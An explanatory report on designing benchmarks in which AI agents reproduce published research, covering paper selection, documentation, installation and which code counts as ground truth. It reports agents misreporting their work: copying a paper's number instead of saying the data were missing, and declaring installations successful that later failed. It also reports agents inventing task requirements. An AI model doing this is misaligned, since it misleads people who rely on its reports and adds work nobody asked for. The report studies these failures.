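Of the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues' agent verified, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest were blocked or had no experiments. A benchmark with these proportions would measure how agents perform on a typical paper from the conference, but it would include only about a dozen Reimplement papers, which have no code. One success more or less would change the Reimplement score by about eight percentage points, compared with three if the tier had 33 papers.

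Salunkhe and colleagues chose equal tiers because they wanted to compare them. The disadvantage is that the overall average describes no real collection of papers. It can be corrected, however, by weighting each tier according to its share of the conference. The strongest agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 Run papers, 9 of 33 Retrain papers and 4 of 33 Reimplement papers, or 27% overall. Its weighted rate is

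(0.33 × 14/34 + 0.44 × 9/33 + 0.13 × 4/33) / (0.33 + 0.44 + 0.13) ≈ 30%.

The difference is small here because the tier with the lowest score is also the rarest. Weighting cannot correct for differences within a tier. The pool of 200 needed a median of 14.8 H100-hours, against 3.95 for the 620 eligible papers, because the team deliberately included papers from the high-compute ranges. Within most ranges, however, it took the papers that needed the least compute first. These choices skew the pool in opposite directions, so the 30% is only a rough estimate for the conference.

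### Should a benchmark include papers that cannot be reproduced?

Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include papers whose code does not work, because CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can run code and find the results, not whether the numbers printed in the paper are right. On this view, a broken repository does not help measure that ability, since an agent could do everything correctly and still fail to run it.

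Salunkhe and colleagues argue that excluding papers with missing code or weights removes the variable that matters most, since researchers constantly encounter such papers. Alizadeh and colleagues similarly argue that taking papers from CodeOcean favors projects that are already reproducible.

RECLAIM's results support part of Siegel and colleagues' argument. In 76 of its 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced the papers' results on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake, the random seed or hardware shifted the result, or the paper was wrong. In CORE-Bench, the researchers' own runs would have shown what a correct attempt produces.

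But RECLAIM also shows that selecting only working code can hide much of the difficulty of reproducing papers. Its Run papers come with code, data and weights, yet the best agent reproduced only 41% of them, while agents have nearly perfect scores on CORE-Bench. Part of this gap has other causes. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost, and their agents had to work out the experiment's configuration themselves. Still, code that can be downloaded is clearly less likely to work than code that somebody has already run.

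Alizadeh and colleagues made a closer comparison possible by testing the same two agents on both their own benchmark and CORE-Bench's social science tasks. They removed titles and authors' names from both so that the agents could not easily recognize the papers. Codex got 76.5% of the CORE-Bench tasks right and 62.1% of the others, which would be expected if CodeOcean's tidy capsules are easier to run. Claude Code did slightly worse on CORE-Bench, with 88.9% against 93.4%. It repaired missing libraries and broken file paths in every package of Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark, so untidy code caused it little trouble. The bias toward tidy repositories may therefore matter less as agents improve. Almost every task in both benchmarks has a working solution, so the comparison does not cover results that no agent could obtain.

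The ten "No Data" tasks test whether agents recognize that the data they need are missing. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex recognized this every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Adding the paper slightly improved both agents' scores over the whole benchmark, so a benchmark without impossible tasks would have missed this problem.

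This is a serious problem for Siegel and colleagues' argument because they also want journals to use agents to check submissions, and a journal needs an agent that can recognize the papers that fail. Their argument holds for a narrow test of running code, but not for a test of whether an agent can be trusted as a checker. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them concern missing data. None covers code that runs without errors but contradicts the paper. The tasks do show that a benchmark can include impossible tasks and grade them fairly, as long as people have first established what is missing.

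*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects GitHub issues, the public messages in which users report problems with a repository, for 1,149 recent papers. Each issue describes an obstacle that someone met, so the benchmark's designers do not have to discover it themselves. However, a repository that nobody has tried to use will have no reported problems, no matter how broken it is.

A project can also skip selection almost entirely. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use agents to check the main claims of every paper from that year's conference, whether or not the paper had code. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and counted 266 as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results.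 Coverage this broad helps find papers that deserve a closer look, but the conflicts show why a benchmark needs a way to establish the right answer.

### Finding new papers each year

SUPER's repositories came from Papers With Code. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), which also announces Codesota's own successor. The web address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face. Coursera notes that the old data are still publicly available, so benchmark designers can repeat SUPER's search for older papers but need another index for new ones.

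Salunkhe and colleagues avoid this dependence by having an agent read each paper and its supplement, which also finds more code. Their agent found code for 77% of the NeurIPS papers it verified, while an earlier count they cite found GitHub links in the abstracts of only 19.5% of papers from three 2024 conferences. The two figures cover different sets of conferences, but many authors link to their code only in the body of the paper or upload it as a supplement. A designer who searched only abstracts would wrongly treat these papers as having no code.

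Salunkhe and colleagues say that others can rebuild RECLAIM each year from new conference papers with little human effort, because the agent does most of the sorting. New papers are less likely to have been in a model's training data, and a new set can replace tasks that have become too easy. PaperBench would be much harder to renew, since each of its rubrics took several weeks to write.

A yearly schedule does not guarantee that the papers are new to the models. All four models that Salunkhe and colleagues tested came out after the papers. Conference papers can also be public long before the conference, and at least one of the 100 had been on arXiv since March 2023. To be sure that a model had never seen a paper, designers would have to compare the date the paper first became public with the model's training cutoff date.

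New tasks are not necessarily harder. Siegel and colleagues planned periodic updates to CORE-Bench, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes a revised version, CORE-Bench v1.1. Its developers examined the 45 original test tasks and 27 new candidates, then removed or corrected the faulty ones. The best agent scored 100% on the revised version, and the next four each scored 97.4%. The corrections made the scores more trustworthy but did not distinguish the best agents from one another, because they could already do this kind of work.

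Rebuilding a benchmark with new papers also makes progress harder to measure. If agents reproduce 40% of one year's papers and 50% of the next year's, they may have improved, or the second set may have been easier. Designers can check by running some of the older agents on the new papers, but this makes every rebuild more expensive.

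## How does documentation decide whether a repository can be used?

People who download a repository may be unable to use it because they cannot tell how to install the code, which script to run or which output number to compare with the paper. A benchmark task depends on six kinds of information, which may appear in the README, the dependency list, the code's comments or the paper. The table shows how the lack of each kind would affect the invented review classifier.

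| Information | Effect on the task if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Dependency versions | The agent installs the newest word-splitting library, which treats punctuation differently and may change the accuracy |
| Run commands | The agent cannot tell whether `train.py` or `train_v2.py` produced the published figure |
| Hyperparameters | The agent has to guess how much extra weight rare topics receive, and several reasonable guesses give different accuracies |
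| Data access | The agent cannot get the reviews, or it divides them into training and test sets differently from the authors |
| Labelled outputs | The program prints several accuracies, and the agent cannot tell which one the paper reports |
| Hardware and run time | The designers cannot set a fair budget, and the agent cannot tell a slow run from a stuck one |

Repositories often lack information or data needed to reproduce their results. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 380 repositories and found a list of dependencies in 37.6% of them, version numbers in only 21.6%, and the data or at least a sample of it in 37.1%. Of the 286 repositories whose code involved randomness, 64.3% fixed the random seed.

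Some gaps stop the program with an error, so the agent at least knows it has more work to do, while others let the program finish with a wrong number. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had agents rerun experiments from 36 recent machine-learning papers and found both kinds. For one paper, an agent could not find a set of image-processing libraries that worked together on its graphics processor, so six tasks never ran. Another paper did not explain how to combine four distances into one score. The agent added them up and reported 60, but the paper's figure was their average, 15. In a third repository, the code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label without raising an error. The model's loss, a measure of its mistakes, was 8.898 instead of the paper's 2.303.

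### Repairing a task without making it too easy

Poor documentation makes a task realistic, but it can also allow several correct answers. If the classifier's authors never stated the weight for rare topics, two careful agents could choose different values and get 82.9% and 84.5%. A grader with a tolerance of one percentage point would fail the first agent because of the missing weight. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tests whether agents can recover social science results from a paper's text and data. It concludes that success depends on the paper's clarity and completeness as well as on the agent.

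The *SUPER* team fixed its tasks by adding its experts' decisions to the instructions. It told the experts to keep default settings wherever possible, so they only had to decide what the defaults left open, such as which character should separate two pieces of text. The experts also recorded the commit they used and the final version of every package, so that the team could rerun their solutions after the repository or its dependencies changed. The added instructions settle the choices that affect the answer, but the agent still has to install the software. Writing them takes a lot of work because somebody has to solve every task before an agent can attempt it.

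Siegel and colleagues instead relied on selection, accepting only capsules with a README and labelled outputs. But a README can be a single line, so requiring one guarantees little. The sentence in the task prompt about what to run probably does more to make the Hard level fair. Requiring labels excludes cases like the four distances, where the hard part is working out how the program's output became the number in the paper.

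Salunkhe and colleagues leave most gaps for the agent to fill, but to set each task's budget, they had to know how much computing the experiment required. They could take this directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 tasks and estimated it for the other 80, mostly from the experiment's settings. If an estimate was too low, an agent could fail despite doing everything right. This was probably rare, since failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their budget.

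Designers can also create the faults themselves. *Process-level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* introduces EnConda-Bench, which inserts wrong commands or confusing steps into a correct README for the agent to find and repair. The designers have the original README, so they can grade the repair exactly, but the inserted mistakes may differ from those that researchers make.

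### DeployBench: installing research code on a bare machine

Both new and experienced researchers find setting up the code the hardest part of reproducing an experiment, according to a study cited in *SUPER*. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately. It has 51 tasks based on research code released between 2008 and 2025: 25 in AI, 19 in computer systems and seven in other sciences. The agent receives the paper, the repository and a new cloud machine running Ubuntu Linux. For the 22 tasks that need a graphics processor, it also has to install the driver.

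Agents are not allowed to use Docker because a ready-made container would remove the work that the benchmark is meant to test. If a repository includes a Dockerfile, the agent must carry out the equivalent steps directly on the machine. Five tasks also need a modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which a container cannot supply because it shares the host machine's kernel.

The agent is told to install everything, run a simple test and write a report that ends in "success", "partial" or "failed". It has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, and does not know which experiment will decide its result. When it stops, a hidden program runs a shortened experiment from the paper, such as a single pass through the training data. The program searches the log for common errors, such as crashes and missing libraries, then checks for output that only this experiment would produce.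 Wang, Qian and colleagues wrote their own installation script for each task, and all 51 scripts pass the hidden check.

Five models attempted the tasks using the same scaffold, OpenHands. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the most, at 51.0%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 47.1%, Gemini-3.1-Pro at 27.5%, Grok-4.20 at 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini at 7.8%. All five failed the same 19 tasks, each of which combined at least two kinds of problem, such as a wrong library version and a missing driver.

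Of the 181 failed runs, 82 ended in an error that the log search caught. In the other 99, the software seemed to work but did not produce what the experiment required. More time would not have helped in most cases, because the agent chose to stop in 102 of the failed runs, and in 60 of those it reported success. In one such run, GPT-5.3-Codex was working with AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. It installed the authors' library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden program then ran the authors' training script, which crashed because a Hugging Face library was missing.

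Wang, Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to agents misjudging when they have finished. This is partly fair, because the instructions say that experiments will run on the machine later, and an installation that cannot start the repository's training script is not ready for them. But the instructions also suggest a small demo as the test, forbid the full experiments and leave the agent to guess which experiment counts. SUPER's experts specified this kind of decision in the task. Rerunning the agents with the experiment named would show how many of the 102 failures came from a wrong guess.

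Ten of the tasks use code from 2011 to 2018 that nobody has updated since 2020, and every model did worse on these than on the rest. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, calls functions that its libraries have since removed. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the old functions from modern ones, changed eight other files and passed. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced some names in the code, could not get further and correctly reported partial success. SILT's README could not have covered this problem, because the functions were removed after it was written.

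*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 93 installation tasks, found that agents sometimes made changes that did not persist, so a person who took over the machine could not continue the work. Agents also invented task requirements, and 38% to 89% of their actions were unnecessary compared with the best human solution.

### Does better documentation lead to more successful reproductions?

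When people reproduce research, the evidence that releasing code helps is stronger than the evidence about how well the code must be documented. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the 22 whose data they could get. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33%). If sharing code made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time in a sample this small. The standard was also lenient. They counted one paper as reproduced after completing only one of its ten experiments, because that result agreed with the original.

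Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that documenting the data matters but documenting the code does not. For five papers, the dataset they found online differed from the one described, and four papers lacked an explanation of how the data was split for training and testing. They failed to reproduce any of these papers. Almost all the problems with code, such as unclear versions and unstated random seeds, were in papers that they did reproduce.

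This is weak evidence that code documentation is unimportant. "Poor documentation of code" was recorded only once, but most code problems can appear only in papers that released code. Only one of those seven papers failed, so there were almost no failures that poor documentation could explain. The finding about data is more believable, but some of it may also come from missing code, because a released script often shows exactly how the data was divided.

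Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, randomly chose eight papers with code from a 2021 conference on language processing. Six had a README, a list of dependencies and scripts for training and evaluation, but the researchers could reproduce only two of these six. They could reproduce neither of the two papers without such documentation. One of those two had a repository with just a single file of functions and no indication of which function belonged to which experiment.

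The four documented papers that failed had faults that a checklist would miss. One program crashed after an hour, and another mixed up data on the CPU and GPU. A third needed a file no longer online, and a fourth depended on an unmaintained scoring package. In this small sample, documentation looks necessary but far from sufficient. Even the two successes were modest, since Arvan and colleagues counted any attempt that produced results as a success. One model scored 5.81 where the paper reported 33.2.

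*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) describes a test in which people ran computational social science methods under three conditions. Participants with ordinary repositories had to make major changes to the code most often. Those with improved documentation did so less often, and none of those who also had a ready-made installation reported major changes. But the installation did not help people judge whether their output was right.

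There is better evidence for agents, because Wang, Meng and colleagues tested the same models on the same tasks with and without a prepared package. Claude Opus 5 first worked through each paper's experiments and produced a package with repaired code, an installation procedure, a script to start each experiment and a guide to the settings. New agents then attempted 1,029 tasks with either the original repository or the package. The average success rate of four models was 76.4% with the repository and 92.6% with the package. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained most, from 67.6% to 90.8%, and Opus 5 gained least, from 89.2% to 94.7%. The difference between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9, which suggests that much of the original ranking depended on how well each model made up for what the repository lacked.

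The package contains more than documentation, so the researchers also removed its parts one at a time, testing only Claude Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 papers.

| What Sonnet 5 received | Tasks reproduced |
|---|---|
| Original repository | 73.9% |
| Another agent's leftover code, scripts and logs | 81.2% |
| Full package | 93.0% |
| Package without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Package without the installation procedure | 88.5% |
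| Package without the guide | 89.2% |
| Package without the starting scripts | 89.9% |

Each of the four parts seems to help, and removing any one lowers the success rate by only three to five points because the others partly make up for it. Their ranking is uncertain because the comparison was run only once, and success rates in the main experiment typically varied by one to three points between repeats. The results also cover only tasks that people had already reproduced. Of the 1,463 results that Wang, Meng and colleagues originally selected, 186 (12.7%) were blocked by faulty code or missing files or dependencies, and a better guide cannot supply missing files.

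Good documentation did not always help. Across the four models, the package turned 813 failures into successes but 136 successes into failures. An agent can copy a wrong choice from a guide, and a complete README can still contradict the paper.

### What disappears after a repository is chosen

A repository can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the software it depends on changes. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) pinned 39 cases of research code to particular commits and tried to run them with current software. Only 13 could be evaluated at first, and limited repairs raised this to 24. The failures do not show that the code was broken when its authors published it.

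Links to code and data also stop working over time. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found dead links for 4.8% of the materials from 2022 papers and 29.8% of those from 2017 papers. For 2018 papers the figure was 22.6%, compared with 5.43% in an earlier study that it cites. The two studies may not cover exactly the same papers, but the increase is consistent with links failing as they age. Failure rates also depend on where the files are hosted. About a third of the links to temporary online drives were dead, while a GitHub link normally fails only if the owner deletes or hides the repository.

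Packages disappear more slowly. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) reports that 96.4% of the source code for packages in Guix, a large collection of free software, could still be downloaded from its original location after one year, and 91.5% after five. But small losses add up, because a program may need every one of its dependencies. If each of 20 packages independently had a 96.4% chance of remaining available for a year, all 20 would remain available in only about 48% of cases. The real risk is probably lower, since popular packages rarely vanish and many projects download from central indexes that keep old versions.

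Some papers depend on a language model that a company runs on its own servers. The company can change or withdraw the model, and the authors have no copy to archive. Wang, Meng and colleagues dropped four of the 50 papers they had sampled because the experiments needed closed models. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) points out that the unusual machines some experiments rely on can also disappear.

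### What pinned versions and stored containers preserve

Pinning a dependency means recording its exact version. This would fix the invented classifier's punctuation problem, because every agent would install the same version of the word-splitting library. But the pinned version may stop being available for download, or may not run on newer versions of Python or newer graphics processors. Arvan and colleagues therefore recommend that authors release a complete container.

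Authors often release a Dockerfile, which downloads most of the software again each time somebody builds the container. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build Dockerfiles from 2,000 GitHub repositories, and only 56% worked. Building the working ones twice produced identical files for only 2.7%, or about 21% after changes to the build settings. A benchmark does not need identical files, since a different timestamp does not affect a model's accuracy, but some of the differences came from dependencies without a fixed version, which can change a result.

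In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) distinguish three standards for a Dockerfile: it still builds, it installs the same software at the same versions, or it produces an identical copy. A benchmark needs the second. Solarin's 56% refers to the first standard and the 2.7% to the third, so the share of Dockerfiles that would serve a benchmark probably lies between them.

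Storing the finished container, called an image, avoids the downloads, but someone has to keep this large file available. Malka and colleagues note that images usually work on only one type of processor and are hard to inspect or update. An image also cannot preserve data that the program downloads while it runs, or a model that runs on a company's servers.

A stored image has another disadvantage for a benchmark, because an agent that receives it no longer has to do the installation work. Designers can keep the image and give the agent only the repository, but then the agent may fail because a package is no longer available, while the designers' copy still works. Designers can detect this by running a script that installs everything from scratch, like those Wang, Qian and colleagues wrote for DeployBench, on a new machine before each round of testing. Without such checks, a broken task looks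 like a failure by the agent, and CORE-Bench has already lost one task to a dead link.

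## Can the authors' or the community's code serve as ground truth?

Code that installs and runs without errors may still compute something other than what the paper describes. If a benchmark treats that code's output as ground truth, it can penalize agents that follow the paper. The reference implementation can be the authors' own repository, a third party's reimplementation, a solution that hired experts write for the benchmark, or a version of the authors' code that the benchmark's designers have repaired.

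### What each kind of code is evidence of

The authors' repository is the best available evidence of what they did, because they presumably got their results with some version of it, though perhaps not the one they released. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), which presents a dataset of mismatches between papers and code, gives several innocent reasons for them. Different people may have written the paper and the code, the authors may have simplified the method in the paper to keep it readable, or they may have changed the code without updating the manuscript. CORE-Bench and AutoExperiment both take their gold answers from runs of the authors' code.

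A third party's reimplementation reflects how another programmer understood the paper. If it reaches the published result without borrowing from the authors' code, it supports the paper more strongly than a rerun does, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. If it falls short, the number alone is not enough to tell whether the paper, the original code or the new code is at fault. Raff's many failures suggest that reimplementations often fall short.

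People publish reimplementations when the authors have released no code, or when they want the method in a different framework. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found some of these unofficial repositories when they searched GitHub, and kept them because other researchers might base experiments on them. An unofficial version can therefore become the standard one even if nobody has compared it with the original. In a 2018 study that Baumgärtner and Gurevych cite, Henderson and colleagues compared public implementations of the same reinforcement learning algorithms and found large differences in performance that came from details missing from the papers.

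An expert's solution shows that a competent person can complete the task as worded, and it records the answer that person got. When a solution failed its checks, the *SUPER* team asked the expert to correct it or corrected it themselves, so some reference solutions are partly the designers' work. Readers can learn little about the papers from the gold answers, because the authors never published numbers for such small or altered experiments.

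A repaired version shows what the method produces after someone fixes the faults they noticed. Correcting a file path doesn't change the method, but changing a calculation replaces the authors' judgment with the benchmark designers'. Even a repair that looks harmless can do this by accident. In the invented review classifier, installing the newest word-splitting library fixes the crash but lowers the accuracy to 81.5%.

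### Choosing between several implementations

Most designers avoid this choice by starting from the repository the authors linked to. When several versions exist, the most informative test is to run each one and see which comes closest to the published results. One matching number is weak evidence, because a version without the paper's main idea may produce a similar number, as the invented classifier does when trained without its weighting rule. A match across several experiments is much stronger evidence, but running them all takes time and money.

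Whether a repository is official matters most when the target is the number the authors reported. Even then, the newest commit may not be the right one, because the authors may have changed the method since publication. A recently updated repository is more likely to run on current machines, but each update can take it further from the code behind the paper. Unofficial copies can also miss corrections. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, point out that when researchers copy code between projects, each bug has to be fixed by hand in every copy. Installing the code as a library would avoid this, but only about a quarter of the repositories they found in papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) support it.

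Popular code makes better ground truth because more users find more faults, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the code is correct. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 GitHub issues from 1,890 repositories and found only 42 confirmed mismatches between paper and code. Popular code is also more likely to have been in a model's training data, which is a reason to prefer obscure repositories.

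Licensing can rule out a repository's code as ground truth, however good the code is. If a repository has no license, GitHub's terms allow the public only to view it and copy it within the site. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found a license file in only about half of the ICML repositories, a share that barely changed between 2014 and 2024, although 95% of the 2024 repositories had a README. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used only permissively licensed repositories for the part of their dataset in which they planned to redistribute modified code.

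Checking the license first makes sense because it can rule out a version before anyone runs it. Among the remaining versions, matching the paper's results should count for more than official status, and popularity should count least.

### What counts as a disagreement

No paper describes all of its code, so a count of disagreements between a paper and its code depends on which omissions matter. *Dude* (2026), which describes a system for finding these mismatches, gives the example of code that stores a model's numbers in eight bits to save memory. A paper on model compression has to mention this because it directly affects the memory savings the paper is about, but in a paper about a new kind of attention it is a trivial detail.

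Baumgärtner and Gurevych count a mismatch between paper and code as a discrepancy only if it meaningfully changes the method, the experiment or the mathematics. The code may implement a step differently, such as with another formula, include an important component that the paper doesn't mention, or omit a step that the paper describes. They exclude ordinary bugs, which they consider unrelated to how the paper describes the method. They also exclude default settings that differ from the paper's if users can select the paper's values without editing the code.

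The dataset has 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. Language models first picked out 364 possible discrepancies from GitHub issues and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce published work. People then removed those that did not fit the definition, leaving 124. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 checked these against the paper and the code, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. All 92 are substantive by this definition, but they are not necessarily errors in the results, because the code may be what the authors intended and the mistake may be in the text.

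The dataset cannot show how common discrepancies are, because it started from reported problems. A count for 20 of the papers suggests that people report only a small share. Baumgärtner and Gurevych added the valid discrepancies that three language models had found, left out minor ones, and reached a total of 129, or more than six per paper.

### How often published papers and code disagree

*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) gives a better estimate because it uses a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. Its system, AuditOwl, retrieved code for 87 of them. An agent compared each paper's claims with its repository, and a separate pass then tried to refute the agent's findings. This left 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. AuditOwl rated 388 of them (64%)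 as high or medium severity, and about half came with a small program that a person could run to check the finding.

Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of the findings, from 30 papers, and judged two to be wrong and another ten to be correct but trivial. If the rest are equally reliable, about 550 of the 609 findings are correct and nontrivial. This is the strongest human check in any of the large audits discussed here, but it covers only what AuditOwl reported, so it doesn't measure how much AuditOwl missed. Even a correct, nontrivial finding may not change the paper's conclusion.

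Many of the discrepancies were gaps in the code, and many others were differences between the described and implemented methods. AuditOwl also found bugs and serious flaws in method. It could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of the papers. A public repository can lack the script for the table that a benchmark uses as its target. This may help explain RECLAIM's low scores, even on papers with public code, since its papers come from the same conference.

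#### SAI's review of leading ICML papers

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, went further, using a system that ran the experiments in a paper's released code and compared the output with the paper's claims. In July 2026 it published a review of all 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation that year, about 0.7% of submissions. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The system reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80% in eight.

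*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another press account, also reports that the system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight of them, but it gives a different total of 92 papers with at least five claims that could be checked. The share above 80% is therefore either 7.6% or 8.7%, which makes little difference. The more serious problem is that 程 describes the other 58 papers as irreproducible, when many of the claims that the system did not reproduce had not been tested at all. 机器之心 reports that the median paper scored 28% to 30% overall, but 42% to 50% after SAI excluded experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had.

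Cost explains some of the gaps. SAI estimated that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and more than $100,000 for each of 17 papers. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available. Neither press account mentions people checking the system's verdicts or gives a count of substantive errors.

Both accounts do describe two clearly nontrivial discrepancies. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the model its authors released had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a model judge, but its repository contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table.

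Hugging Face's public event on papers from the same conference had a less discouraging result. Abid reports that 23% of the papers examined had at least one falsified or contested claim. The two figures are hard to compare, since a claim that nobody managed to test lowers a paper's score in SAI's review but doesn't count as contested in Hugging Face's figure. The event's tests were also much smaller. Hugging Face gave $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, and a method that fails in a small experiment might still work at full size.

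#### The economics study

The largest count comes from economics, where leading journals have long required authors to submit replication packages containing their data and code. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations in 4,452 such packages from five top journals. The model flagged a difference from the findings published in the article or its appendix for 3,460 packages, or about 78%.

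The 78% figure counts every article in which the workflow flags any discrepancy, and a single article and its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, so it does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. In the study of 110 economics and political science articles described earlier, teams of people reproduced the results in about 85% of cases. That study used a different sample, and its teams checked whether a result held up, while the workflow looked for any mismatch. Schwartz and colleagues use the discrepancy check partly to test whether their workflow interprets the original code correctly, so a flag can also result from a mistake by the workflow. They do not aim to evaluate the articles, and they give no overall count of errors that change a conclusion. Their figures for appendices are still incomplete.

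In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested, removing one unit of data, such as a single person or country, changed some reported estimate by more than 100%. Two programs that differ only in how they handle one unusual record could therefore give very different results, even though both seem to follow the article.

### How well these disagreements can be detected

Benchmark designers cannot rely on language models to find every mismatch between paper and code when they screen repositories. Of the models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best, and each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. Components that appear only in the code were the hardest to spot. A model can search the code for each step that the paper describes, but most lines of code have no counterpart in the paper and do not need one. The discrepancies that the models reported were usually right.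 In a check of predictions that matched no known discrepancy, 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's were valid.

Those detection rates are probably out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, five in six by February 2026 and 99% in July 2026 (Codex 5.6 Sol). The 99% was measured on papers with one error each, and finding that error is a different task from comparing a long paper with a large repository. But given such fast progress, the best models of late 2026 are unlikely to still miss half of the discrepancies in SciCoQA.

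Running the code can also reduce false alarms. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tested this on papers and repositories that AI agents had written. An audit that only read the code flagged every inconsistent repository but also many sound ones. ReAgent, a system that turns a paper's claims into experiments and runs them, had a better balance between catching inconsistent repositories and not flagging sound ones.

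The paper's text can also be wrong, so when an equation and the code disagree, a benchmark designer cannot assume that the equation is right. Late in 2025, researchers used a GPT-5-based checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong equations and faulty calculations. 程 reports that the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and that 83.2% of its flags were correct. About 31% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one mistake that could affect how readers interpret the results.

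### A worked case: two learning rates

In the invented example, suppose the authors give a learning rate of 0.001 in the paper, but `train_v2.py` uses 0.0005 by default. The learning rate controls how much each training step adjusts the model. One agent runs the script as released and gets 84.0%. Another notices the difference, sets the rate to 0.001 and gets 82.6%. The grader accepts answers within one percentage point of the gold answer.

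| Ground truth | Gold answer | Agent with the code's rate (84.0%) | Agent with the paper's rate (82.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure printed in the paper | 84.2% | Correct | Wrong |
| Authors' code as released | 84.0% | Correct | Wrong |
| Third party's reimplementation, written from the paper | 82.9% | Wrong | Correct |
| Expert's solution, with default settings kept | 84.3% | Correct | Wrong |
| Authors' code, changed by the designers to match the paper | 82.6% | Wrong | Correct |

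Both agents worked carefully, but the one that read the paper more closely fails in three of the five rows. The result in the expert's row depends on the expert's instructions. Keeping the defaults, as in *SUPER*, means using the code's rate. If the expert had been told to follow the paper, the rate would have been 0.001 and the verdicts would have flipped.

The authors probably trained with the code's rate, 0.0005, and wrote the wrong number in the paper. Repeated runs with 0.0005 gave 84.0% and 84.6%, on either side of the published 84.2%, while the paper's rate, 0.001, gives a result well below it. If 0.001 had given 84.1%, the results would not have shown which rate they used. The choice would not have affected the grade either, but it could still matter to someone who trained the classifier on hotel reviews.

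Audits would also differ on whether to count this case. Baumgärtner and Gurevych would exclude it if users can set the rate with a command-line option, and would consider including it if the value is hard-coded. An audit with a broader definition might count it in both situations. Some of the variation between published counts comes from rules like these rather than the quality of the research.

### When imperfect code is good enough

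Siegel and colleagues can defend CORE-Bench against most of these findings, because the agent runs the same code that produced the gold answers. If a script accidentally skips a third of the data, it does so for both the designers and the agent, so their answers still match. The benchmark needs an output that stays the same from run to run and a question that clearly identifies that output, but the paper's claim doesn't have to be true. The model with 6.31% of its parameters trained would make a good task if agents were asked to report its accuracy.

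This defense also applies to part of FrontierCS 2, which measures whether an agent's code is better than the authors'. If the authors' code is slower than it should be, the threshold is easier to reach, but the agent's program still has to run faster than a real program.

The argument fails when the agent has to write code from the paper. In one of Baumgärtner and Gurevych's examples, a network layer multiplies its values by one computed number and adds another. In the paper, both numbers can take any value, but the code first maps them to between 0 and 1. Suppose a benchmark removed the layer's code and based its tests on the original code. An agent that implemented the paper's equation exactly would fail, while one that guessed the undocumented step from the surrounding files would pass.

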